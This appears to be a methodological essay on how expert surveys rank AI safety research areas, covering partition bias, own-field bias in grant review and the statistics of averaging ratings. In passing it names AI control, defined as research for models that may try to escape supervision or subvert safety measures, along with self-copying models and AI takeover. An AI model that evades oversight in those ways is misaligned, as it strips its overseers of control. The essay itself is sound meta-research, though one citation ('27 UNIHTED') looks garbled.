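*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) reports five studies of how people divide probability among listed events. People's estimates were too close to equal, apparently because they started from equal probabilities and adjusted too little for what they knew. The bias was smaller among those who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

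*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgements as a mixture of two things. In simplified form:

stated probability = (1 − w) × real belief + w × equal share

Suppose w is 0.3, and someone thinks that one of five events has a 20 per cent chance. The equal share is also 20 per cent, so they say 20 per cent. If the organisers then split that event into two equally likely halves, there are six events, and the equal share falls to 16.7 per cent. The person now gives each half 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 16.7 = 12 per cent, or 24 per cent for the two together, although their beliefs haven't changed.

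Wording alone can have a similar effect. In an experiment that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, people read part of a job candidate's recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of success. The median answer was 40 per cent when the question suggested two outcomes, success or failure, and 23 per cent when it drew attention to the whole field of candidates. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated this and three other experiments from the same paper with 603 Americans. They replicated most of the results, including this one, but with weaker effects. They found no consistent effect on whether people accepted a risky bet.

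Splitting a category can also lower an estimate. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes a 2004 experiment in which people judged death from disease less likely when the question listed pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease. Pneumonia is an unlikely cause of death, and listing it first seems to have made the whole category less convincing.

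### How far the experiments apply to ratings

Probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so raising one lowers another, whereas a specialist can give every research area a rating of 5. The bias towards equal shares therefore has no direct equivalent in a survey like that of O'Brien and colleagues. Their respondents also rated subjects they knew well, which should reduce the bias further.

The result on missing branches applies better to the survey. The mechanics underused even a branch labeled for everything else, and the survey's respondents had only a text box.

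In a ratings survey, splitting a topic into several areas helps it mainly through luck. Suppose five areas are equally good, with a true average of 3.8 on both scales, and four people rate each. If the ratings have a variance of 1, well within the range the survey found, a mean of four ratings will typically be off by about 0.5. The luckiest of the five areas will then score about 0.6 too high on importance. Its promise score would be 16.6 instead of 14.4, which would put it 18th instead of 32nd in the 2025 ranking. The unluckiest area will score too low by about as much, but the topic still benefits because funders mostly read the top of the table.

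Equal shares may matter more later, when a funder divides the money. Ding and Feldman cite a study in which people picked job applicants from a list grouped by gender, nationality or university. Participants, including experienced recruiters, tended to choose applicants who varied more in whichever characteristic defined the groups. A funder who goes through a ranking category by category might likewise spread grants across the categories without deciding to.

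Earlier answers can also affect later ones. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) models this effect in online questionnaires by treating previous answers as anchors. O'Brien and colleagues randomised the order of their items so that no area always followed a popular one. With three or four raters per area, however, the effects of order may not have averaged out.

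### What the 2025 list left out

O'Brien and colleagues worked mainly from Anwar's overview of language models, so their list included little on other kinds of AI. Robotics, machine vision and whole brain emulation were grouped into a single category of four areas.

Anwar and colleagues had sorted their problems into three groups: scientific understanding of language models, methods for developing and deploying them, and sociotechnical challenges. Sociotechnical research studies how AI systems interact with the people and institutions around them. O'Brien and colleagues left this research out to keep the survey to one kind of work, and suggested that future surveys could cover it.

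The boundary was not very strict. The list included managing conflicts between different values, which comes from the part of Anwar's overview on sociotechnical challenges. It also included ways to prevent a concentration of power in AI, such as decentralised governance, but too few people rated this area for it to get a rank. Anwar's questions about AI's effects on employment have no counterpart on the list, so a funder can't tell how they would have scored. Value conflicts ranked tenth, which is a reason not to assume that the employment questions would have scored badly.

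The 16 research directions that respondents found missing are probably an undercount. Respondents answered the question about missing areas at the end of each category, just after reading a list of what it contained. The mechanics' experiment suggests that even experts notice only some of the gaps in a list they have just read. Nobody was asked what was missing from the field as a whole, and few people were able to point out gaps in the categories that few had chosen. The survey paper gives only the number of new directions, so the next organiser can't add them to a list.

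### Evaluation appears in six categories

Thirteen of the 105 areas are mainly about testing or measuring AI systems. Nine of these belong to the two categories on evaluation. The other four come from four other categories and cover testing the tools that AI agents may use, measuring groups of agents, testing which values a model has, and estimating cyber threats from advanced AI.

Some of these areas overlap a good deal. Cyber evaluations, which ranked fifth, and quantifying cyber threats, which ranked ninth, both involve finding out how much damage a model could do by hacking. O'Brien and colleagues cite the same 2024 report by the British AI Security Institute as example work for both areas and for tests of weapons knowledge, which ranked second.

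Like evaluation, AI control spans more than one entry on the list. It is research on getting useful work from a model that may be trying to escape supervision. O'Brien and colleagues placed it under control mechanisms for untrusted models, which ranked 15th, but acknowledged an important overlap with the monitoring of agents, which ranked fourth.

Even so, splitting the topic can't explain why evaluation did so well. Twelve of the 13 evaluation areas had enough ratings to be ranked, and all 12 finished in the top 25. If they had been no better than average, about four would have. Dividing the topic gave it many places near the top, but would have given it places near the bottom if specialists had thought poorly of it. The 12 results are not independent, because mostly the same people rated all the areas within a category, but those people came from several categories.

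### Merging 14 areas into three

The published means and numbers of raters show how a coarser list would have affected the scores. The three ranked areas on testing for specific dangers (weapons, deception and hacking) had mean importance scores of 4.67, 4.75 and 4.50, from three, four and four raters respectively. Weighted by the number of raters, the average is 4.64. The same calculation for tractability gives 4.27, and the product of the two averages is 19.81.

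The next table does this for three categories: the tests for specific dangers, the five areas on the science of evaluation and the six on interacting agents. All other areas keep their published scores.

| New rank | Research area | Promise score | Old rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 21.25 | 1 |
| 2 | **Tests for specific dangers** | 19.81 | 2, 3, 5 |
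| 3 | Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 19.70 | 4 |
| 4 | Quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities | 18.06 | 9 |
| 5 | Managing conflicts between different values | 18.00 | 10 |
| 6 | **Interacting AI agents** | 17.52 | 7, 8, 11, 16, 17, 18 |
| 7= | Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 17.50 | 12 |
| 7= | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 17.50 | 13 |
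| 9 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 17.00 | 15 |
| 10 | **Science of evaluation** | 16.54 | 6, 14, 22, 24, 25 |

Although nobody's answers have changed, evaluation drops from six of the top ten places to three, plus part of the entry on interacting agents. Confidential computing rises from 23rd to 14th.

The coarser list isn't more accurate, though. It hides the result with the broadest support in the survey, because the detection of latent capabilities, sixth in the original, is merged into an area that ranks tenth. The best level of detail depends on the decision, but a list shouldn't mix single tests with entire disciplines. For a funder deciding where to put $10 million, each area should be roughly the size of a programme that $10 million could pay for.

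### Broad labels and alarming labels

The merged scores assume that someone asked about a broad area would average over its parts. People may instead judge it by the part they think most valuable. If the raters had done this for the science of evaluation, it would have scored 18.59, the score for detecting latent capabilities, and ranked fourth instead of tenth.

Some of the survey's areas were broad enough that raters could give the same score with different research in mind. The description of multi-agent security covered, among other topics, secure communication between agents, whether a few malicious agents could destabilise a large group, and weaknesses that agents pass on through the data they generate. One rater could give the area a 5 because of the first topic, and another could do so because of the second. The raters may therefore have wanted different research, even though the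 area had the second-lowest disagreement in the survey.

The survey offers little sign that areas named after a danger scored higher for importance as a result. Such a name might raise a score because the importance statement was about severe harm, and the connection is easier to see for "deception" than for "circuit analysis". In the category on cybersecurity for AI models, each area had four raters for importance, probably the same four. They gave 4.75 to access control and 4.50 to weight security, both named after techniques, but 4.00 to preventing a model from copying itself to an outside machine, which sounds more alarming. Likewise, limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks scored 3.60, less than the 4.00 for auditing and filtering training data.

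These areas differ in substance as well as in wording, so the comparison can't rule out the effect. Descriptions can also overstate what the research would achieve. The description of weapons tests used the word "ensuring" about a model not being able to easily help someone cause harm, but a test can only show whether it could. Raters may have given the tests credit for the safeguards that would have to follow.

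Organisers can avoid most of this by describing every area by its method and the harm it should reduce. "Cyber evaluations" would become "tests of how well models can hack, to give defenders early warning", and "access control" would become "limits on who can reach a model's weights, to prevent theft".

### Other ways to divide the field

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field quite differently, first by company and then by approach. The approaches include black-box work, which changes or supervises a model through its behaviour, and white-box work, which looks inside the model. This was the research consultancy's third annual review. Its staff went through a year of alignment papers and forum posts, spent about two hours on each entry, and organised some 800 links.

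Arb's review covers work to prevent large unintended harm from future AI systems. It leaves out misuse, policy, secure data centres and general tests of capabilities, so it excludes much of the research on hacking and weapons tests, which did so well in the survey. If experts with the same opinions as the survey's respondents had ranked the review's entries, they would have put different areas at the top.

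The two lists also divide the same work differently. In the review, unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) has its own entry, which includes attempts to stop a model from acquiring the knowledge at all. The survey put those attempts in a separate area, which ranked 62nd, and combined unlearning with other ways of adjusting a model's behaviour, which ranked 67th. Respondents therefore could not rate unlearning on its own.

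Newer work is missing from the older list. For example, the survey has no area for inoculation prompting, which is one of Arb's entries. In this technique, developers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that the bad habit doesn't spread to its other behaviour.

A questionnaire would be better if it included, for each area, how the work is supposed to help and how bad a situation it is meant for. Several entries in the review include the first, and some also include the second. Control, for example, is described as work for a situation in which early powerful systems are actively trying to subvert safety measures. Raters who see such assumptions can disagree with them explicitly. If the assumptions are left out, a low score could mean either that the rater expects the work to fail or that the rater expects it not to be needed.

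The share of areas given to a topic can vary greatly between lists. Seven of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas concerned transparency, while the survey's interpretability category has seven of 105. Dividing $40 million equally among the areas would give this work about $13 million under the first list and less than $3 million under the second. Nobody proposes an equal split, but a funder who starts from one and adjusts too little would end up closer to it than they intended. The Singapore Consensus instead divides research by whether it helps people to assess, build or control AI systems.

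### Testing the list before trusting the ranking

Open submission is the best way to find missing areas, provided that organisers ask before they show anyone a draft. Experts who have read a list tend to stay within it. Organisers could ask the same people twice, first with a blank page and then with the draft, and compare the answers. If the last 20 submissions contain nothing new, the list is probably close to complete for the invited group. It may still lack areas that only outsiders would think of, so organisers should also invite some people from neighbouring fields.

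Organisers can measure the effect of splitting areas or wording them differently by randomly assigning respondents to one of two versions of the list. For example, half might rate five separate areas on the science of evaluation, while the other half rate a single combined area. If the combined area scores higher than the average of the five, raters are probably judging it by its best parts. If it scores about the same, a funder can more confidently merge areas afterwards, as in the table above.

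With a variance of 1, organisers would need about 63 raters for each version of the wording to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference in one area. The 2025 survey had only 53 respondents, but it could still have tested wording across the whole list by randomly showing each respondent either a danger-based or a technique-based label for each area. Its 546 assessments could have detected an average effect of about a quarter of a point. The detectable effect would have been somewhat larger if, as is usual, each person's answers tended to be similar. This test would have shown whether labels matter in general, but not which areas benefited.

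A survey can rank research at two levels of detail without extra respondents. Everyone would first rate the 20 categories, with "I don't know" as an option, and then rate the individual areas in the categories they know best. The first step would take a few minutes, and each category could have had up to 53 ratings. Privacy and fairness would then probably have received a score, even if many of the ratings came from people outside those fields. The second step would show whether a category's rank comes from one outstanding area or from steady support for all its areas. In the first case a funder should pay for that area, and in the second it could reasonably invite proposals from across the category.

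## Choosing the experts and allowing for preference for their own fields

The people who understand a research area best usually work in it. They often chose it because they thought it important, and their salaries and reputations depend on its funding. They may also be right about its importance, since they know which results are solid and what another $10 million would buy. Outsiders have less at stake but may know little about the area beyond the description in the questionnaire.

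Own-field preference is a specialist's tendency to rate their own research area higher than equally informed outsiders would. A specialist's high rating of their own field doesn't prove this preference. For example, someone who left cryptography to work on monitoring AI agents will probably rate monitoring highly, but that may be because they compared the two fields carefully before moving.

O'Brien and colleagues relied almost entirely on insiders, mainly people who had published in each area. They hoped that having everyone rate familiar categories would make any bias "more uniform across areas", but they couldn't check this because the answers were anonymous.

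The organisers could have checked whether respondents favoured their own fields, while keeping the survey anonymous, by asking each respondent which category was their main field. Respondents rated roughly two categories each, so many of them probably rated their main field and another they knew less well, and the organisers could have compared the two sets of ratings.

### A simple model

A rating can be split into three parts:

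rating = merit + own-field bonus + noise

Merit is the average rating that well-informed outsiders would give. The bonus is own-field preference, measured in points on the scale. Noise is every other difference between raters, such as how strict they are or how they read the question. *Debiasing Evaluations That Are Biased by Evaluations* uses the same structure for students' ratings of university courses, which may be biased by the grades the students received.

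The table applies the model to three areas, with invented figures and no noise.

| Research area | Merit | Rating with an equal bonus of 0.5 | Rating with unequal bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 (bonus 0.1) |
| Secure hardware | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 (bonus 0.4) |
| Interpretability | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.2 (bonus 0.8) |

An equal bonus would raise every rating without changing the order, but the unequal bonuses reverse it. If only insiders rate, the organisers can't detect this, because a mean of 4.2 for interpretability could come from a merit of 4.2 and no bonus or from a merit of 3.4 and a bonus of 0.8. Recruiting more insiders doesn't help. If the ratings have a variance of 1, going from four raters to 100 reduces the standard error of the mean from 0.5 to 0.1, but the bonus stays at 0.8.

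Even an equal bonus can distort comparisons between areas on a five-point scale. An area with a merit of 4.8 can gain only 0.2 before reaching the maximum, while one with a merit of 4.2 can gain the full 0.5, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3. If a survey multiplies two ratings, as the 2025 survey did, an equal bonus can also reverse a close result. An area with 4.8 for importance and 2.4 for tractability scores 11.52, just behind one with 3.4 for both, at 11.56. Adding 0.2 to all four ratings changes the scores to 13.00 and 12.96, which puts the first area ahead.

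The survey gives one reason to doubt that the bonuses were equal. Its lowest scores came from people who work on the mathematical theory of deep learning, rating their own field. Perhaps people go into that field because they enjoy the mathematics, without expecting it to prevent disasters, whereas people who study deceptive AI usually do so because they are worried about it.

Using only outsiders would not always make the ratings more accurate, because outsiders make mistakes too. If those mistakes were pure noise, the better choice would depend on the number of raters, because the average squared error of a group's mean is the bonus squared plus the variance divided by the number of raters. Suppose insiders have a bonus of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, and outsiders have no bonus and a variance of 2. With four raters, the typical error (the square root of that average) is 0.61 for insiders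 and 0.71 for outsiders. With 16, it is 0.53 for insiders and 0.35 for outsiders. On these figures, a survey with as few raters per area as the one in 2025 would do better to ask insiders.

### What grant reviewers do with research close to their own

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI safety experts favor their own fields, but economists have studied something similar in medical research. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examined grant decisions at the US National Institutes of Health and found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area.

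An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes the method in detail. Li collected almost 100,000 applications and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so comparing related and unrelated applicants directly would have been misleading. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who are similarly qualified but have less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

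Li also needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications. NIH applicants have to show preliminary results so advanced that they often publish the work even without a grant. Li therefore counted citations to the papers each applicant published around the time of the decision on the same topic as the application.

With these data, Li could separate bias from expertise. Bias improves the chances of all related applicants, good or bad, while expertise helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones. In the 2013 draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 3 per cent, as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in quality would. Since only about one application in five succeeded, this was less than one percentage point. The committees were also over 50 per cent more sensitive to quality when a permanent member was related to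 the applicant. On balance, the benefit of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 per cent.

An experiment at an American medical school had the opposite result. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, asked 142 researchers to score short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Each researcher scored 15 of the 150 proposals, chosen at random, from 1 to 10. About a third of the researchers had published on these diseases. The researchers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. To measure how close a proposal was to a researcher's own work, Boudreau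 and colleagues compared its subject keywords with those of the researcher's papers.

In a study by Boudreau and colleagues, researchers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. The closest pairs of researcher and proposal had scores about one point lower than the most distant pairs, which is a large difference given that the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. Researchers who had never published on the diseases gave scores 0.37 points higher on average. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more about a proposal, and that most of what others miss is flaws. They found little sign of self-interest, since scores rose steadily with distance, without a special penalty for the closest rivals, and senior researchers behaved much like junior ones.

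The distant researchers' scores were too high on average but no more scattered than the specialists'. This contradicts the calculation above, which assumed that their errors were pure noise. Recruiting more of these researchers would not have corrected the bias.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contradiction:

- NIH reviewers knew who had applied, so some of the favouritism may have been towards people rather than subjects.
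- NIH committees discussed the applications, which gave an enthusiastic member a chance to persuade the others. The medical school's researchers scored alone.
- Li measured closeness by whether a reviewer had cited the applicant, and Boudreau and colleagues by shared keywords.
- An NIH grant averaged $1.7 million, while the proposals at the medical school competed for prizes of $2,500 and a better chance of a grant later. Reviewers may have had less reason to promote their field when less money was involved.

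Both effects can occur together. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) analysed 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of research. Scores from specialists in a proposal's subject predicted how well the funded projects would do, and scores from other reviewers did not. Specialists were generally accurate about proposals they disliked, but made large errors about their favourites, many of which did worse than they expected.

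The foundation didn't assign reviewers at random, and Franzoni and colleagues could observe results only for funded projects, though they tried to correct for this statistically. Their study and Li's also rely heavily on citations to measure success. Because citations mostly come from people in the same field, who may share the reviewers' enthusiasms, both studies could make specialists look better informed than they are.

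None of these studies asked reviewers to rate a whole research area. A specialist who criticizes a colleague's proposal may still want more money for the field, so the harshness seen at the medical school might not appear in a survey like the one in 2025. I expect experts' preference for their own fields to raise ratings of whole areas more often than it lowers them, but there is no direct evidence.

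The pattern Franzoni and colleagues found is still a useful guide. Insiders' low ratings, such as the one for deep learning theory, deserve more trust than their high ones. The perfect importance score that three people gave to forecasting new abilities needs confirmation from people outside that field.

### When the whole group leans one way

Comparing fields within a survey can't reveal a bias that all the participants share. They may have the same friends, employers or expectations about the future, and whoever chooses whom to invite determines how much they have in common.

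A February 2026 survey by the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people working on threats to humanity's survival, shows the problem. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers published. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields as those most in need of significantly more resources. Only 15 per cent, or about nine people, chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. Respondents most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States.

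The other 85 per cent may still have considered technical research important, but thought that it already had enough money or that three other sub-fields needed it more. The result doesn't contradict the 2025 survey, because that survey's list did not include advocacy. But a funder who read only one of the surveys would get a very different impression of where the next grant should go from a funder who read only the other.

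One critic called the exercise an echo chamber. The critic said that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of views, recommended memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled the participants, and presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. The critic guessed that the circle represented about 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The critic was mainly objecting to another result, that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power. Several of the memos had emphasised this danger.

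The organiser accepted that the event selected people concerned about existential risk, and that some had read the memos before answering. However, many had probably answered earlier or had held their views for a long time, and after the first few recommendations, participants' votes determined which memos were prominent. The organiser also thought the results showed a wide range of opinion. Comparing answers from before and after the memos appeared could settle part of this dispute, but it would not show how people who were never invited would have answered.

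Another critic named five schools of thought that the summit should have covered, including academic machine learning and the movement to pause AI development. An attendee thought about half were decently represented. The second critic suggested the stricter test of whether the organisers had invited the strongest opponents of the prevailing view from each school.

The mix of people clearly affected at least one result. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing a takeover by AI systems with harmful goals (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2). Those who expected AI to be able to do more than 90 per cent of jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. With enough people from the first group, the average would have favoured spending more.

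### Adding outsiders to a survey

Organisers can measure own-field preference if they record each rater's specialty and have some of them rate areas outside it. The next table continues the invented example. The hardware researchers are stricter and rate every area 0.3 points lower than the others do.

| Raters | Monitoring agents | Interpretability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring researchers | 3.9 | 3.4 | +0.5 |
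| Interpretability researchers | 3.8 | 4.2 | −0.4 |
| Hardware researchers | 3.5 | 3.1 | +0.4 |

The hardware researchers have no stake in either area, so the 0.4 by which they rate monitoring above interpretability is an estimate of the real gap in merit. Their strictness doesn't matter, because it lowers both ratings equally. The monitoring researchers put their own area 0.5 ahead, which implies a bonus of 0.1 for their own field. The interpretability researchers put their own area 0.4 ahead instead of 0.4 behind, which implies a bonus of 0.8. Without the hardware researchers, the organisers would know only that the two bonuses add up to 0.9.

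Differences in strictness between raters are worth correcting for. At the medical school, the evaluator's identity explained 19 per cent of the variation in scores, not much less than the 26 per cent explained by the proposal itself. In the 2025 survey, one strict rater could lower the scores of a whole category. Boudreau and colleagues suggest adjusting scores statistically for each evaluator's habits and distance from the subject. This requires raters to score some of the same items, so organisers could ask everyone to rate the same five areas in addition to their own category.

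The organisers should assign the extra areas, either at random or by giving everyone the same ones, because respondents who choose for themselves will probably pick neighbouring fields they already like. Outsiders also need more than a two-line description of each field, perhaps a page on what it has achieved and what it costs.

Asking experts to rate areas both inside and outside their own field would work better for estimating the average bonus they give their own field than for correcting the ratings of individual fields. Suppose 53 people each rate five areas in their field and five outside it, with a variance of 1 for each rating and a standard deviation of 0.5 in how strongly people favour their field. The organisers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average bonus of about 0.3 points. But the bonus only changes the ranking if it differs between fields, and detecting a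 half-point bonus in a single field would take about 20 of its specialists. For 20 fields, that is 400 people, more than seven times as many as answered the 2025 survey.

With fewer people, organisers could publish the insiders' and outsiders' averages side by side instead of correcting the ranking. When the two agree, a funder has less reason to worry about own-field preference. If insiders are much more enthusiastic, they may know of a promising result that outsiders have missed, so the funder should ask them for it. If insiders are less enthusiastic, the evidence from grant review suggests that the funder should take their doubts seriously.

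### Whom to invite and what to ask them

Choosing experts by their well-known papers favours people who publish. Engineers who protect data centres may know a great deal about hardware security without having written a paper. People who have left a field are also useful, because they understand it but no longer depend on its funding, although some will have left because it disappointed them. To avoid drawing only on their own circle, organisers could list the main schools of thought in advance and ask someone from each to name several experts, including a critic of the organisers' own views.

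Organisers also need to define "expert". In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 publications on developing machine learning systems and found that the publications often left expertise undefined. A questionnaire could ask for a respondent's main category, how many years they have worked in it and which other categories they have done research in. In a small field, these answers could identify someone, so organisers should publish them only for larger groups.

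Respondents should also declare their interests, including shares in a company that sells security tests and plans to apply for a grant in an area they are rating. Organisers could ask whether respondents expect to seek funding in each area within two years, then recalculate the ranking without those who do. If enough raters remain, an area that keeps its place is a safer choice than one that drops sharply.

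Excluding everyone with an interest in a research area would go too far, because it would remove most of the people who understand the area. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li warned against rules so strict that close colleagues can't review each other's work, because "You lose too much information." NIH reviewers with a real conflict of interest must withdraw, according to 27 UNIHTED's *Peer Review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH)*, but withdrawal makes more sense later, when a funder chooses between named applicants. A specialist in monitoring agents can advise on how much money the field needs without scoring a colleague's application.

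## Turning ratings into a ranking

To rank the research areas, O'Brien and colleagues averaged their specialists' ratings of each area's importance and tractability, multiplied the two means, dropped areas with fewer than three ratings on either scale, and sorted the rest by the product. The minimum number of ratings chosen affects the top ten much more than the decision to multiply.

### Averaging a five-point scale

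An average treats the step from "neutral" to "agree" as equal to the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". These answers have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, checked three psychology journals and found that every article analysing such data had assumed equal steps. They show that this assumption can reverse the true order of two groups. In an example from the blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis (2017), the film with the clearly higher average star rating comes out lower in a model that drops the assumption.

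The order of two areas in the survey depends on how much each step on the rating scale counts. Detecting latent capabilities has a higher mean importance (4.38) than building verifiable AI architectures (3.92). But the published means and variances imply that only seven of 16 raters gave latent capabilities a 5, while at least seven of 12 gave verifiable architectures a 5. On the stretched scale of the 2026 security workshop, where a 5 counts as 100 and a 4 as 10, verifiable architectures would score at least 58 for importance and latent capabilities 49.

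Liddell and Kruschke recommend an ordered-probit model. It assumes that each rater has an opinion somewhere on a continuous scale and answers "agree" when that opinion falls between two thresholds, which the model estimates from the data. This may improve the ranking only slightly. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, simulated panels scoring grant proposals and found that a model with equal steps recovered the true ranks about as well as models without them. However, their simulated assessors used evenly spaced thresholds, which favored the model with equal steps.

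### Adding instead of multiplying

Multiplying two ratings is also open to objection. Hospitals that use failure mode and effects analysis, a way of anticipating mistakes, multiply three ten-point ratings to decide which possible failure to tackle first. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) calls this mathematically flawed, partly because the same one-point change can have very different effects. Raising one rating by a point adds 64 to the product if the other two ratings are both 8, but only 24 if they are 3 and 8.

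The ranking also depends on how the organisers number the answers. If they coded the same answers from −2 to 2 instead of 1 to 5, access control, with means of 4.75 and 2.75, would score 1.75 × −0.25 = −0.44. Optimisation and loss landscape analysis, last in the published ranking, would score −1 × −0.67 = 0.67 and overtake it.

In the top ten, however, it makes almost no difference whether one adds or multiplies. The reason is a piece of school algebra:

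importance × tractability = ((importance + tractability)² − (importance − tractability)²) ÷ 4

Multiplying the two means therefore gives the same order as adding them, except that it deducts a quarter of a point for a one-point gap between them and a full point for a two-point gap. No area in the top ten has a gap above 0.75. If O'Brien and colleagues had added the means, the same ten areas would have led the table, joined by research on how language models reason, tied for ninth. Further down, access control would have risen from 44th to joint 36th. Ignoring tractability would have changed the ranking more, since only five of the top ten would have kept their places.

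Multiplying averages also hides disagreement. Suppose one rater gives an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 5. Both averages are 3, so the area scores 9, although each rater's own answers multiply to 5. To avoid this, organisers could multiply each person's two ratings and then average the products.

### Where to set the cut-off

O'Brien and colleagues could equally well have required four or five ratings instead of three.

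With a minimum of four raters per area, the areas ranked first and second would have been dropped, along with seven others. A minimum of five would have left 42 of the 76 areas, including only four of the published top ten: monitoring agents, detecting latent capabilities, and two areas on groups of interacting agents. Monitoring agents would have ranked first. Five of the new top ten would have concerned interacting agents, mainly because that category had about seven raters.

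A higher minimum isn't clearly better, because it discards the answers of specialists who know small fields. But any cut-off, such as three ratings, treats an area that just meets it as fully reliable and an area one rating short as worthless. A funder who sees only the final table can't tell which areas barely met the minimum.

### How far off a score could be

Sorting gives every area its own place, however small the gap to the next. If one of the four people who rated cyber evaluations had given it one point less for tractability, it would have dropped from fifth to joint ninth.

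The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the organisers had drawn different raters from the same pool. For a product of two means, with I for mean importance, T for mean tractability and n for the number of raters on each scale, it is approximately:

standard error = √(T² × variance of importance ÷ n + I² × variance of tractability ÷ n)

The survey's best-supported result, for detecting latent capabilities, has means of 4.38 and 4.25, variances of 0.38 and 0.20, and 16 raters. The standard error of its score of 18.6 is √(4.25² × 0.38 ÷ 16 + 4.38² × 0.20 ÷ 16), or about 0.8. A 95 per cent interval, roughly two standard errors on either side, runs from 17.0 to 20.2. That range includes the published score of every area from third place to 16th.

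The next table gives the same calculation for five areas whose variances O'Brien and colleagues published.

| Research area | Raters | Promise score | 95% interval | Published ranks within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring LLM agents | 9 | 19.7 | 16.9–22.5 | 1–16 |
| Detecting latent capabilities | 16 | 18.6 | 17.0–20.2 | 3–16 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 14–15 | 17.4 | 15.4–19.4 | 5–25 |
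| Data centre security | 7 | 14.2 | 8.3–20.2 | 3–71 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 13.1 | 8.2–17.9 | 11–71 |

The formula assumes that raters answer independently of each other, and that someone who rates an area's importance unusually highly is no more likely to do the same for its tractability. The second assumption is probably wrong, because enthusiasts for an area would tend to rate both highly. If the correlation between the two ratings were 0.5, the standard error for latent capabilities would rise to 1.0 and the interval would widen to between 16.6 and 20.5. The intervals should be somewhat wider still, because seven or nine raters give only a rough estimate of the variance.

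O'Brien and colleagues published variances for only 15 areas, the five lowest and the ten highest. A variance of 1 is a reasonable guess for the others. On that assumption, an area with four raters and a mean of 4 on both scales, such as pluralistic value alignment, has an interval from 10.5 to 21.5, so it could rank anywhere from first to 61st.

### Small groups at both ends of the table

Eight of the 76 ranked areas had only three ratings for importance. Three of these areas finished in the top 12 and the other five in the bottom nine. Each of the eight had a mean importance rating of at least 4.67 or at most 2.67, while the 14 areas with ten or more ratings had means between 2.90 and 4.38.

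Small groups are more likely to have extreme averages because they have fewer other answers to offset one or two unusual ones. With a variance of 1, the mean of three ratings is typically off by 0.58, and the mean of 16 by 0.25. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes what happens when people overlook this. The American counties with the lowest rates of kidney cancer are mostly rural and thinly populated, but so are those with the highest rates, so the low rates are not evidence that country life is healthy. In Pennsylvania, small schools were four times as common among the 50 best in a reading test as their number would predict, and even more common among the 50 worst. Philanthropists were then paying to break up large schools, partly because small schools were overrepresented among the best performers.

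Chance doesn't fully explain the survey's pattern, because if the eight areas were unrelated, several would probably have landed in the middle. But four of them make up the category on the mathematical theory of deep learning, and three belong to the category on how language models learn, reason and scale. The eighth is weapons tests. Areas within a category probably share the same three raters, so a strict or generous group would shift the ratings of the whole category.

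Strictness could explain why all four areas of deep learning theory scored badly, although they may also deserve their low scores. It can't explain the scores in the other category, because the raters there, probably the same three people, clearly distinguished between areas. They gave the forecasting of new abilities and research on reasoning a mean of 5 for importance, but gave the theoretical limits of transformers, the design behind most language models, only 2.33.

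Heyard and colleagues correct for strictness by estimating each assessor's scoring habits along with the quality of each proposal. In the five Swiss fellowship panels they studied, the variance between assessors was a third to three-quarters of the variance between proposals. In a larger funding scheme, differences between proposals were much larger than differences between assessors. The fellowship panels had discussed only the middling applications, and differences in strictness matter most when the items being rated are close together, as the survey's research areas often are.

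Like the adjustment that Boudreau and colleagues suggest, this one works only if assessors rate some of the same items. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) gives the example of one reviewer who never scores below 0.6 and another who never scores above 0.4. If they review different papers, their scores can't show which paper is better. The survey's respondents often rated more than one category, so some of their answers could help compare categories, but only for someone with access to the individual answers.

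### Pulling thinly rated areas towards the average

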